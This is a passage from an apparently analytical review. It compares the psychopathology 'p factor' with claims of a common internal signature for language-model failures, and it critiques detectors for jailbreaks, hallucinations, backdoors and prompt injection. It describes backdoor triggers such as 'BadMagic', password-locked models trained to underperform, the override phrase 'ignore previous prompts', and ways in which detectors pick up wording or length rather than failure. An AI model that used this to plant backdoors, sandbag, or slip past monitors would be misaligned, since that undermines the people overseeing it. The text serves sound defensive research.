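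This is a good defence of the scores, but it leaves little evidence that the factor exists. With three groups of disorders, the higher-order model can't provide that evidence, because it and the correlated-factors model always fit equally well. The one-factor model can be tested, and it tends to fail, as it did in the twins. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* reports that, in data from a large US health research programme, a single general factor fitted worse than each of eight models with correlated factors.

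Two sets of p scores can also agree closely even when their loadings differ. Pettersson estimated the loadings on the general factor in eight samples and then reversed their order in each. In Swedish records of 14 diagnoses, depression had the highest loading, at 0.79, and eating disorders the lowest, at 0.47, so Pettersson swapped these two values and reversed the rest in the same way. The scores from the original and reversed models still correlated at 0.93 in this sample and at 0.87 on average across all eight. Pettersson suggests that a general factor is defined by all the measures that load on it substantially, not just by the order of their loadings. But if reversing the loadings changes the scores so little, they must behave much like a simple total of the measures.

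Fried and colleagues had already made this criticism. In two waves of a US survey, they found that the general factor correlated at 0.99 and 0.87 with the number of diagnoses a person had, and they recommended using the total instead. Pettersson replies that a high correlation between a factor and the corresponding total is what psychometricians call reliability, so it should count in the factor's favour. Pettersson adds that the correlations were probably too high, because Fried and colleagues had not allowed the total to correlate with the narrow factors. Allowing this in Swedish data lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.57. But the second reply weakens the first. If the squared correlation measures reliability, 0.57 means that the general factor accounts for only about a third of the variation in the total.

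### When the general factor is really a specific one

In the original p factor model of 2014, the narrow factor for thought disorders had a negative estimated variance, and the team removed it. *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* (Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues, 2021) explains why this changed the meaning of p. Without the narrow factor, a person's scores for the three thought disorders in the model (mania, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder) depend only on the general factor and error. The general factor then has to be whatever these three have in common, which is thought disorder.

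The three disorders had loadings of 0.73, 0.97 and 0.82 on p, and nearly identical loadings of 0.73, 0.98 and 0.83 on the thought disorder factor in a model without p. People's scores on the two factors correlated at 0.997. According to Heinrich and colleagues, the researchers could have obtained the same p from those three disorders alone. This undermines the theory that disordered thought is at the core of p. Greene and colleagues call such inferences largely tautological, because p in that model was already a measure of thought disorder.

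A narrow factor that loses its variance or its loadings in this way has collapsed. The algebra for three correlations, used earlier to find the loadings of three failures, shows when to expect it. Heinrich and colleagues asked 450 people about sadness, poor appetite and trouble concentrating, with three questions on each. Sadness and concentration correlated at 0.74, sadness and appetite at 0.52, and appetite and concentration at 0.40. If a general factor accounts for all three correlations, its share of the variance in sadness is

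0.74 × 0.52 / 0.40 = 0.96.

The same calculation gives its shares of concentration and appetite as 57% and 28%. Only 4% of sadness is left for a narrow factor. When the researchers fitted a bifactor model, the loadings on narrow sadness were indeed small (0.32, 0.11 and 0.21) and not significant. The "general" factor correlated at 0.98 with a factor estimated from the three sadness questions alone, even though the model fit the data closely (CFI = 0.999).

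The narrow factor that collapses belongs to the group that correlates most strongly with the others. If all three correlations were 0.5, the general factor would account for half of each group's variance and no narrow factor would collapse. In another study that Heinrich and colleagues cite, thought disorders correlated at 0.85 with internalizing and 0.58 with externalizing, while those two correlated at only 0.33. The general factor's share of the variance in thought disorders would then be 0.85 × 0.58 / 0.33 = 149%, which leaves the narrow factor with a variance of −49% even though all three correlations are positive.

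In a review of 82 bifactor studies from several areas of psychology, at least 50 had collapsed or otherwise odd results. The domain that takes over the general factor also varies. Heinrich and colleagues reinterpreted published models of p and found that it stood for thought disorder in some and depressed mood in others. In one study of families, it stood for autism in the children and separation anxiety in their mothers. Haywood and colleagues gave up on the bifactor model but had the same problem with a one-factor model, in which p correlated at 0.996 with internalizing. A general factor of failure in language models could also end up standing for a single domain. If a model's tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged correlated strongly with both hallucination and jailbreak compliance, "general failure" might turn out to measure giving in to users.

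Heinrich and colleagues recommend the bifactor-(S−1) model, which has one narrow factor fewer than there are domains. Researchers choose a reference domain in advance, on theoretical grounds, and give it no narrow factor. The general factor then measures the reference domain by design, and each remaining narrow factor measures the part of its domain that the reference domain can't predict. These narrow factors may correlate. If r is the reference domain and j and k are two others, the correlation between their narrow factors is

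(φⱼₖ − φⱼᵣφₖᵣ) / √((1 − φⱼᵣ²)(1 − φₖᵣ²)),

where φ stands for the ordinary correlations between domains. With sadness as the reference, the correlation between appetite and concentration drops from 0.40 to 0.02, so sadness accounts for nearly all of what they share. With appetite as the reference, sadness and concentration still correlate at 0.67. Every choice of reference gave a CFI of at least 0.998, so fit can't tell researchers which one to choose. Once they have chosen, however, the meaning of the factor stays put. When the team replaced appetite and concentration with early waking and indecision, the scores on the general factor hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

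Applying the same formula to the invented failure rates used earlier, with hallucination as the reference, lowers the correlation between jailbreak compliance and backdoor success only from 0.56 to 0.45. Hallucination would therefore explain only a small part of what the other two share. This approach is easier to interpret, but the statistical model no longer contains a factor common to all the failures. It only measures how strongly each of the others correlates with hallucination.

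Pettersson disputes that p is as unstable as its critics say. Watts and colleagues had reviewed 12 studies that used the same family of child questionnaires and found that the loadings of three important scales on p ranged from 0.17 to 0.87. In ten studies, the correlation between p and negative emotionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Pettersson traced the eight lowest loadings to a single Dutch cohort, and six of them to teachers' ratings. Several of the low correlations came from studies that used different raters for p and emotionality or measured the two years apart. The pattern of loadings and the relationship between p and intelligence were nearly identical across four cohorts of Swedish men, each with over 300,000 members.

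A third study found that the loadings in a clinical sample did not match those in two community surveys. Pettersson attributes the mismatch to the clinical sample, in which 72% of patients had major depression, compared with 16% to 18% in the surveys. When nearly everyone has a disorder, it can't correlate much with anything. The average correlation between diagnoses in the clinical sample was only 0.18, half that in the surveys. A set of language models chosen because they all hallucinate badly would distort a general factor in the same way.

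Pettersson's evidence shows that p replicates when researchers use similar measures on similar people. But replication doesn't establish what p means, since a factor that collapsed into thought disorder in every sample would also replicate perfectly. Southward and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find the meaning by testing five theories. They found that p correlated at 0.88 with neuroticism, 0.88 with impairment in daily life and 0.87 with impulsivity, so they could not tell from the data which of the three best explained p. The correlations were lower with disordered thought, at 0.78, and cognitive functioning, at −0.25. They concede that diagnostic criteria already include distress, impairment and impulsive behaviour, which could make some of the correlations circular.

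A real general factor can also disappear when researchers select narrow groups. In *One p-Factor for All?*, Haywood, Baughman and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 people from the published p factor model and divided them into 63 overlapping subgroups according to their symptoms and factor scores. Only eight subgroups gave an acceptable solution for any of four factor models, and none did for the original bifactor model. The simulated data had p built in, but each subgroup contained only people from the same third of the p scores, so p varied little within it. The paper treats the result as a difficulty for a universal p, but it is better read as a consequence of how the subgroups were selected.

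### Shared raters and response styles

Method variance can produce a general factor from unrelated symptoms. Suppose parents rate their children on ten unrelated symptoms, and some parents rate more harshly than others. If harshness accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating, every pair of ratings will correlate at 0.20. A one-factor model with all loadings at √0.20 ≈ 0.45 will then fit perfectly, but the factor will measure how harshly the parents rate.

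Self-report questionnaires have a similar weakness. Some people choose the middle of a scale whatever the question, and others prefer the ends. Most healthy people answer "never" to most questions about symptoms, so someone who always ticks the middle box will seem moderately ill in every respect. These habits, called response styles, can make answers correlate even when the symptoms don't.

Watts and colleagues looked for rater effects in three samples of children. The children, their parents and their teachers had all rated the same 18 symptoms. The general factor weakened after they adjusted for who did the rating. They left open whether the raters were biased or had seen the children in different situations. For example, the parent and the teacher may both be right if a child is anxious at school and calm at home.

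To separate these explanations, Pettersson reanalysed a study of 940 participants, in which five to eight judges had watched the same people for one to three days in interviews, group discussions and coffee breaks. Averaging the ratings removed most of the judges' individual quirks. Pettersson then extracted the first principal component, the weighted total of the ratings that captures the most variation. "Anxious" loaded 0.76 on this component, "distrustful" 0.56 and "social poise" −0.80. Pettersson considers it similar to a general factor.

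This evidence is weaker than it looks. Any set of correlated ratings has a first principal component. These ratings also described personality, not psychiatric symptoms. Averaging removes only the biases that differ between judges, so if all the judges think better of likeable people, the average will still contain that bias. "Charming" loaded at −0.72 and "physically attractive" at −0.38, as one would expect if the judges' general impressions had affected their ratings.

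Predictions across raters are stronger evidence that p is not purely a product of the raters. In the Swedish studies where p predicted later outcomes, the information about symptoms and the information about outcomes came from different sources. A harsh parent can inflate all of a child's symptom ratings, but this wouldn't cause a criminal conviction years later. Total problem scores from children, parents and teachers also correlate at 0.54 on average. Some of p probably does come from the raters, though. Pettersson attributed the inconsistent loadings and correlations to who did the rating and when, which implies that measurement affects p a good deal. Research on language models can have an equivalent of a shared rater, for example when all the failing prompts come from one source.

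### Correlation without a common cause

A clean one-factor solution doesn't show that one thing caused the correlations, even if the measurements are accurate. Southward and colleagues note that some researchers regard p as a purely statistical result of components that are positively correlated for other reasons. Psychologists who study intelligence have worked out two ways this can happen.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling model in 1916 as an alternative to Charles Spearman's general intelligence. In this model, the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and each test draws on many of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same elements, even if no element is important by itself.

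The mechanism works equally well for language models. Suppose that 1,000 small features of training vary independently from one language model to another and matter equally. A random 360 of them affect hallucination, another random 640 affect jailbreak compliance, and 490 affect backdoor success. On average, hallucination and jailbreak compliance will have 0.36 × 0.64 × 1,000 ≈ 230 features in common, so their correlation will be

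230 / √(360 × 640) = 0.48.

For the other two pairs, the same calculation gives 0.42 and 0.56. These are the correlations from the earlier example, in which a general factor had loadings of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. They match because two failures that depend on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of the features correlate at √pᵢ × √pⱼ on average, which is a product of two numbers, as in the one-factor model. Adding more failures won't distinguish this case from a real general factor, because a one-factor model will still fit. The factor here summarizes many small influences, and no single direction inside the models has to correspond to it.

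Genetic studies can't easily rule this out for p because they are hard to interpret. Grotzinger and colleagues tested whether individual genetic variants act on p or on narrower factors. They found 66 variants linked to p in a bifactor model and only two in a higher-order model, and concluded that a single dimension of genetic risk had little utility. But when Pettersson simulated variants that affect both p and at least one narrow factor, the test wrongly rejected p about 98% of the time, so the negative result is weak evidence against p. Family studies do find that the genetic influences on different disorders overlap, partly along a general factor. However, Thomson's model also predicts many genes that each slightly raise the risk of several disorders.

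The second mechanism is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed for intelligence in 2006. Here the abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

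dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The level of ability i is xᵢ, its speed of growth is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Symptoms could reinforce each other in the same way. Insomnia, worry and low mood might each rise by 0.2 for every unit of the other two. Solving the three equations gives, for insomnia,

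x₁ = 1.11K₁ + 0.28K₂ + 0.28K₃,

and the same pattern for worry and low mood. Each symptom now contains some of what originally belonged to the others. If the three K's are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the symptoms nevertheless all correlate at 0.5. A one-factor model will fit them perfectly, with loadings of 0.71, though no common cause exists.

Caspi and colleagues want research on p to move from comparing statistical models to testing what p predicts. Experiments can go further and help distinguish a common cause from mutualism. If insomnia, worry and low mood merely share a cause, a pill that acts only on sleep will leave the other two unchanged. Under mutualism, they should improve as well. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by suppressing one failure and measuring the others. The intervention would need to act on that failure alone, because removing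 a common cause would also reduce all the failures.

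## Detectors that cover several failures at once

The dispute over p is about correlations among symptoms, but the usual evidence for a common signature in language models is a detector that catches several kinds of failure. The detector's training and test data matter more than its accuracy in determining which of the four claims it supports (one method, transfer, a shared cause or correlated failure rates).

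### One recipe and three classifiers

AbnorDetector, which Zhou and colleagues built, starts by choosing where in the model to look. It treats the outputs of each layer's attention step and multilayer perceptron (MLP) as separate candidates. For candidate i, it averages the activations over normal inputs to get Nᵢ and over abnormal inputs to get Aᵢ, then computes the cosine between the two averages:

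Sᵢ = Nᵢ·Aᵢ / (|Nᵢ| |Aᵢ|).

AbnorDetector ranks the attention and MLP candidates separately and keeps a fixed share of each, such as the half with the lowest cosines, where the two averages differ most in direction. This ranking is crude because it can miss candidates that separate the groups well. If the averages were (10, 0) and (10, 1), their cosine would be 0.995, so the candidate would rank low. But with little noise, the second number would separate the groups perfectly.

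AbnorDetector next extracts features from the activations at each input's last token. The Full version uses the activation values, while the Lite version only counts how many values in each chosen candidate exceed a threshold, such as 0.2 for Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-3.1-8B has 64 candidates, two for each of its 32 layers. If Lite keeps half of them, it uses 32 counts per prompt, while Full with a quarter of them uses 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 values. A five-layer neural network then classifies the input as normal or abnormal.

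Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each failure and chose the layers again each time. For jailbreaks, they used 400 ordinary requests and 400 attacks of four kinds. For hallucinations, they took 1,600 questions from four datasets and added either a correct answer or a false one from the dataset, so the false answers in these tests were given to the model, not generated by it. For backdoors, they poisoned each model with the triggers "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", then compared prompts with and without a trigger.

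AbnorDetector's average accuracy across four models was 97.43% for jailbreaks, 82.69% for hallucinations and 91.96% for backdoors. The jailbreak figure gives equal weight to four sets of attacks and one set of normal requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 80%. AbnorDetector scored much higher because it also recognised at least 95% of the normal requests. The jailbreak and backdoor averages are for the Lite version. With a quarter of the candidates, the Full version averages about 99.5% on jailbreaks, 99.8% on backdoors, and between 88% and 92% on hallucinations, depending on the model.

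The hallucination results varied greatly between datasets. Full was almost always right on Drowzee, a set of questions built from knowledge bases such as Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, it averaged only 67.96%, and Lite did little better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the other datasets come with background knowledge, which the team put into the prompt, so a false answer contradicts the prompt. TruthfulQA has no such passages. If they are right, AbnorDetector mostly detects contradictions within a text and is much worse at detecting false statements about the world.

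They also tested the jailbreak classifiers on two collections of attacks left out of the training data, MASTERKEY and WildJailbreak. Full scored between 91% and 100%. Lite scored 71% on WildJailbreak with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and at least 86% in every other case. This is good evidence that a detector can transfer between attacks of the same kind. But they didn't test the backdoor classifiers on a new trigger, the hallucination classifiers on a new dataset, or any classifier on a different failure. They write that jailbreaks and backdoors may need separate classifiers because their features are distributed differently.

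AbnorDetector therefore supports only the claim that one method works on each failure. Training a single classifier on all three failures wouldn't change this, because a five-layer network could learn three unrelated patterns and label them all abnormal. Testing whether a classifier trained on one failure detects another would require using the same layers for both. Researchers could also compare the layers that AbnorDetector chose for each failure, which the paper does not do. If few layers overlapped, a shared pattern would be less likely, though matching layers would only show that the differences occur in the same places.

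### Disturbing the model and measuring its response

Melo and colleagues took their idea from microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements that eyes make while looking at a fixed point. In a language model, they disturb the positional encoding, the signal that represents the order of the tokens. Their method, microsaccade-inspired probing (MIP), runs each text through the model twice, once normally and once after adding these waves to the token vectors:

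sin(t / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(t / 10000^(2i/d)),

where t is the token's position, d is the length of the vector and i numbers its pairs of entries. The original transformer used the same waves to mark position. Llama and Qwen models instead rotate vectors inside the attention step, so for them the waves are an unfamiliar disturbance and not just a stronger version of the usual signal.

MIP then measures how much the disturbance changed the model's attention weights and next-token probabilities. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For each head, MIP computes ‖A* − A‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the attention weights in the normal run, A, and the disturbed run, A*. It adds one number for the change in next-token probabilities. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, so each text produces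 28 × 24 + 1 = 673 numbers, and a small network learns to use them to tell normal behavior from misbehavior.

For comparison, the team ran LLMScan, a detector that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. LLMScan also disturbs the model and measures the effects, but one token or layer at a time, so it needs more computation for longer texts and deeper models. The table gives AUROCs for three models, averaged over the two or three datasets for each kind of misbehaviour.

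| Misbehaviour | MIP average | MIP range | LLMScan average | LLMScan range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.91 | 0.64–1.00 | 0.81 | 0.58–0.97 |
| Jailbreaks | 1.00 | 1.00 throughout | 0.85 | 0.56–0.99 |
| Toxic text | 0.86 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.54 | 0.38–0.69 |
| Backdoors | 0.98 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73 | 0.47–0.96 |

MIP had the higher AUROC in 31 of 33 comparisons, but its advantage is uncertain. All but one of its accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests test sets of only about 50 texts. The comparison may also be unfair to LLMScan. Melo and colleagues list only one to three LLMScan layers per model, and the only one they list for Llama-3.1-8B is layer 35, although that model has 32 layers.

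The choice of disturbance also makes little difference. When the team replaced the waves with Gaussian noise, the average AUROCs for the three models were 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 before. The classifiers seem to rely on how strongly a text's attention pattern reacts to disturbance in general. That reaction may be different for long or strangely worded texts even when nothing has gone wrong. The measure adds up differences over pairs of tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer texts.

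The backdoor results have a more basic problem, which is that Melo and colleagues used standard models without further training and do not report implanting any backdoors. In such a model, the word "BadMagic" has no backdoor to activate. Another of their datasets compares a text that gives the year as 2023 and describes a decision to write safe code with one that gives it as 2024 and describes a plan to insert a vulnerability. MIP can distinguish the two, but neither text activates a backdoor in the model that reads it. The tests of false statements have a similar limitation, since the model only reads sentences such as "The country of the Acropolis of Athens is Italy."

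The team did not test whether a classifier trained on one misbehaviour could detect another. They seem to have trained a separate classifier for each dataset and model, so they didn't test transfer between two jailbreak datasets either. Such tests would have been easy, because a given model produces the same types of measurements for every text.

The paper comes closest to comparing the failures in a set of maps of Llama-3.2-3B, which show the attention heads where normal and misbehaving texts differ most. For backdoors, these heads are concentrated in layers 21 to 23, and some of them can individually separate the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7. According to the captions, the strongest differences for jailbreaks, false statements and toxic text are also in the middle-to-late layers, although the main text says that toxicity has little localized signal. But the paper doesn't calculate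 how many heads the failures have in common. Three layers of this model contain 72 heads, so failures that appear in the same layers could easily involve different heads.

MIP, like AbnorDetector, supports the claim that one method works on several failures. Its evidence covers jailbreaks and reading false statements, but not backdoors, because none of the tested models had one.

### The shape of many activations

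*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studies how thousands of activations are arranged, instead of examining them one at a time. It mainly investigates indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model retrieves. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, though some of the hidden instructions came from benchmarks of harmful requests.

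Their method, persistent homology, describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. Each point is the last-token activation of one prompt. The method connects any two points closer than a distance ε, then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, separate clusters merge, and chains of points close into loops, which later fill in. The method records the distances at which these changes happen. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at distances of 1 and 2, which average 1.5. Doubling the spacing between the points would double the average.

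At each layer they studied, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal activations and 64 samples of the same size from prompts with hidden instructions. In the second group, clusters merged at greater distances, and fewer loops formed, but those loops persisted over a wider range of distances. They call this topological compression. The name is a little misleading because the points are further apart, although they form fewer small structures.

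Merging distances increased in all six models tested, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The results for loops were less consistent. The number of loops had no clear trend in the largest model, Llama 3 70B, and the difference in number reversed at the last layer in Phi3-mini. The difference in how long loops lasted also reversed at the last layer in Mixtral.

The paper's abstract describes an analysis of six models under two attacks, but the team tested backdoor fine-tuning on only two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained these on 3,347 synthetic questions to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. This is the reverse of an ordinary backdoor, because the trigger restores normal behaviour. They report topological compression in these models too, so the evidence that both attacks produce the same pattern comes from two models.

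For prompt injection, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of samples apart perfectly at every layer the team tested in all six models. This is much easier than recognising a single bad prompt, because each sample is an average over 4,096 prompts. A measurement that is a tenth of a standard deviation higher in failing prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.53 on single prompts. Averages over 4,096 prompts have a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same measurement would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on them. The samples must also overlap, because 64 samples without shared prompts would need 262,144 prompts and the dataset has only about 62,000. A classifier's test samples therefore contain many prompts that were also in its training samples.

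A standard linear method can detect the attacks without topology. On single activations from Mistral 7B, it was 99.5% accurate even at the first layer. Fay and colleagues' approach has the advantage of allowing comparisons between models. A direction in Mistral has no obvious equivalent in Llama, because the numbers in the two models' activations mean different things, but researchers can count loops in both.

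The pattern's link to failure is less clear. The team also measured how widely activations spread around their neighbours, and separated attacks that the model carried out from those it refused or ignored. In the middle layers, activations spread more widely than normal when the model carried out or ignored the hidden instruction, and were more tightly concentrated when it refused. An ignored attack is not a failure, so this measure seems to respond partly to the presence of a hidden instruction.

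This study provides more evidence of a common signature than AbnorDetector or MIP because it reports the same change under two different attacks. But the researchers only observed that the patterns were similar. They didn't train a classifier on one attack and test it on the other, so the study doesn't establish transfer. It also doesn't establish a shared cause, because they didn't alter the pattern to see whether the models' behaviour would change. They didn't compare failure rates across the six models or study hallucination, and they leave open whether compression is a general property of adversarial attacks and misaligned models.

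### Attacks that share a trigger by definition

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection, backdoors and adversarial attacks as a single category, "prompt trigger attacks". In each case, the attacker adds a trigger to a prompt, and the combined prompt produces the response the attacker wants. The trigger might be an instruction to ignore previous prompts, a planted word such as "cf", or a small change that misleads the model. In one example, adding "#Disappointed" to a positive film review makes a model classify it as negative.

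UniGuardian looks for triggers by hiding words. The model first answers the prompt normally. UniGuardian then makes many copies of the prompt, masks a few random words in each and measures how much the model's scores for its original answer change. A prompt of 100 words gets 200 copies, each with about four masked words. For copy i, the change is

Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(Lⱼ))²,

where k is the number of tokens in the answer, Lⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the model's scores for token j with the original and the masked prompt, and σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. UniGuardian calculates how many standard deviations each Sᵢ lies above the average for that prompt. The largest value is the prompt's suspicion score. If masking a few particular words changes the answer far more than masking others, those words may be a trigger.

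Lin and colleagues also prove that masking part of a trigger disrupts the attacker's answer more than masking other words. However, the proof assumes that the model is especially sensitive to the trigger words, which is most of the conclusion. The answer to a normal prompt can also depend heavily on a few words. For example, masking the name in a question about a person's birthday should change the answer a lot.

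Prompt length can also affect the score, because the score is the highest of many values and longer prompts have more copies. Even if the values were random and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.2 for a 20-word prompt with 40 copies and about 3.0 for a 200-word prompt with 400. An attack that adds a long instruction could therefore raise the score slightly just by making the prompt longer.

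In experiments with models of about 3 to 70 billion parameters, UniGuardian had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90 on five sets of prompt injections and jailbreaks. On adversarial tags such as "#Disappointed", it scored 0.75 to 0.81. It did best on backdoors, scoring 0.94 to nearly 1.00 on two triggers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The paper says that UniGuardian consistently had the highest scores on prompt injection, but an existing method, SmoothLLM, had a higher AUROC in two of the 20 comparisons. The researchers included only attacks that had succeeded, so they were studying real failures, but the results don't show whether UniGuardian can distinguish a successful attack from a failed one.

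UniGuardian needs no training, so the same detector works on all three kinds of attack. That is close to the claim that a detector transfers. But each AUROC was calculated on a single dataset, which doesn't show that one cut-off would work everywhere. Suppose normal prompts scored 1 to 2 and attacks 3 to 4 in one dataset, while normal prompts scored 5 to 6 and attacks 7 to 8 in another. The AUROC would be 1 in both, but a cut-off of 2.5 would flag every normal prompt in the second.

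The results also don't show a shared internal pattern, because UniGuardian reads only the model's output scores. In all the attacks, the answer depends unusually strongly on a few words, and Lin and colleagues chose the attacks partly for this reason. The definition leaves out most hallucinations, which occur without an added trigger. UniGuardian doesn't suit every backdoor either. If the trigger is a writing style, masking a few words may leave it intact, and the researchers say the method doesn't cover attacks that rewrite a whole prompt in another style.

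## How the choice of data can create a common signature

Most of these detectors learn from a contrast set, so they pick up whatever distinguishes its two groups. The failure is one difference, but if the failing prompts also happen to be longer, a detector can use length instead. When the datasets for several failures share the same accidental difference, the detectors trained on them will have something in common even if the failures don't.

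### A shared nuisance

Subtracting the average activation of the normal cases from that of the failing ones gives a direction that contains every average difference between the groups. Let s be the part that comes from the failure, and c the part that comes from a nuisance, meaning a difference unrelated to the failure, such as length or odd wording. If the data for hallucination and for jailbreaks contain the same nuisance, the two directions are

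d_H = s_H + c and d_J = s_J + c.

Suppose the failures are unrelated, so that s_H, s_J and c are all at right angles to one another, and suppose s_H and s_J have the same length, |s|. Vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero, so d_H·d_J reduces to c·c = |c|². By Pythagoras's theorem, each direction has a squared length of |s|² + |c|². The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

|c|² / (|s|² + |c|²).

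If c and s are equally long, the cosine is 0.5. If c is twice as long as s, the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Even if the nuisance part c is only half as long as s, the cosine is 0.2, far more than would be expected by chance.

A third failure with the same nuisance has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two. If researchers treat these cosines as correlations, a one-factor model fits them perfectly. Each failure has a loading of √0.5 = 0.71 on the general factor, which is c. Adding a fourth or fifth failure doesn't expose the mistake if its data also contain the nuisance.

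Transfer tests can fail in the same way. Suppose the activations have noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and s and c are each 2 units long. The hallucination probe then has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own data and 0.84 on the jailbreak data. All of that transfer comes from c. If the nuisance were reversed in the jailbreak data, for example because the attacks were shorter than the normal prompts, the cosine would be −0.5 and the AUROC would be 0.16.

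### One set of normal prompts for every failure

Comparing every failure with the same normal prompts has a similar effect, even when the failing prompts share no irrelevant feature. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0, 0) for hallucination prompts, (0, 1, 0) for jailbreak prompts and (0, 0, 1) for normal prompts, so no two groups share an active component. Subtracting the normal average gives the directions (1, 0, −1) for hallucination and (0, 1, −1) for jailbreaks. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, and this similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same normal average from both.

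If f_H and f_J are the averages of the failing groups and n is the average of the normal group, then d_H = f_H − n and d_J = f_J − n. Here −n takes the place of c in the earlier algebra. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between d_H and d_J is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. If each failure had its own unrelated normal group, the cosine would be 0.

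A common signature can appear even when the groups don't differ at all. If researchers draw 100 hallucination prompts, 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 normal prompts from the same source and only label them differently, the three averages will differ slightly by chance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these chance deviations are nearly at right angles to each other, so the two "failure directions", both measured from the same normal average, will have a cosine of about 0.5. Using 1,000 normal prompts lowers this to 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.09. But a larger normal group doesn't help if all its prompts have the same peculiarity, such as coming from one collection of instructions.

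Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem in AbnorDetector by giving each failure its own normal cases, but the normal and failing groups in their data differ in other ways.

### What else differs in AbnorDetector's data

| Failure | Normal cases | Failing cases | What a classifier could detect besides the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Ordinary instructions | Prompts from four collections of attacks | Harmful topics, attack templates, odd suffixes, prompt length |
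| Hallucination | Questions followed by a correct answer | The same questions followed by a false answer | Answer length, writing style, conflict with the supplied passage, how unexpected the answer is |
| Backdoor | Prompts without a trigger | Prompts with a trigger | The trigger words and their position |

The ordinary instructions come from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a request for a tutorial on making a website and a request for a tutorial on making a bomb that ends with an adversarial suffix. A classifier could tell these prompts apart by topic or suffix without detecting whether the model complies. The researchers drew the attacks at random from existing collections and do not mention checking which ones succeeded. They also point out that one of the four kinds of attack uses a complex but fixed template, which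 a classifier can easily recognise once it has seen it.

The classifiers succeeded on two unseen collections of attacks, but Zhou and colleagues report no new normal prompts in that test. A classifier that flagged every prompt unlike those in Alpaca-GPT4 would also have passed, so the result is weaker evidence than it seemed.

In the hallucination data, a supplied falsehood may be something the model would never have written, so a classifier could detect that the text is unexpected. Such a classifier wouldn't help much with real hallucinations, because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

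The problem with HaluEval, one of the four question sets, is simpler. Its false answers are usually much longer than its correct ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. On balanced data, a rule that calls every answer of 25 characters or more false would be right about 92.5% of the time. On Llama-2-7b-chat, AbnorDetector's Lite version was right 92.8% of the time and the Full version 98%.

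The Full version must use more than this cut-off, but the extra information need not be about truth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that people wrote HaluEval's correct answers while a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier that only counted the words in each answer separated the correct answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.966. Zhou and colleagues attribute AbnorDetector's poor results on TruthfulQA to that dataset's lack of background passages, but HaluEval may also have been easier because its correct and false answers differ in length and authorship.

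In the failing backdoor prompts, the trigger "BadMagic" appears at random positions and the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" always comes at the start. Any classifier that can recognise these words will separate the groups, whether or not the trigger changes what the model does. Melo and colleagues do not report implanting backdoors in any of their models, so they ran something close to the necessary control by accident. Their detector still had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on texts from VPI, the type of attack that uses "Discussing OpenAI" here.

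In all three of AbnorDetector's comparisons, the failing text tends to contain something extra, such as an attack template, a longer answer or a trigger. This extra content could be the shared nuisance c, so a high cosine similarity between the three directions would be hard to interpret without further controls.

### Probes that learn the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts detect harm or just wording. They trained classifiers on the last-token activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98%. On two other sets of malicious prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, the classifiers caught between 0% and 43%. Those trained on the 70-billion-parameter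 Llama's activations, with malicious prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, caught about one malicious prompt in 200.

Random guessing would have caught about half, so these classifiers had learned something that made new malicious prompts look harmless. They had probably learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench mostly contains commands, as Alpaca does, so a classifier that relied on this difference would do very well on ForbiddenQuestions and miss nearly every prompt in AdvBench.

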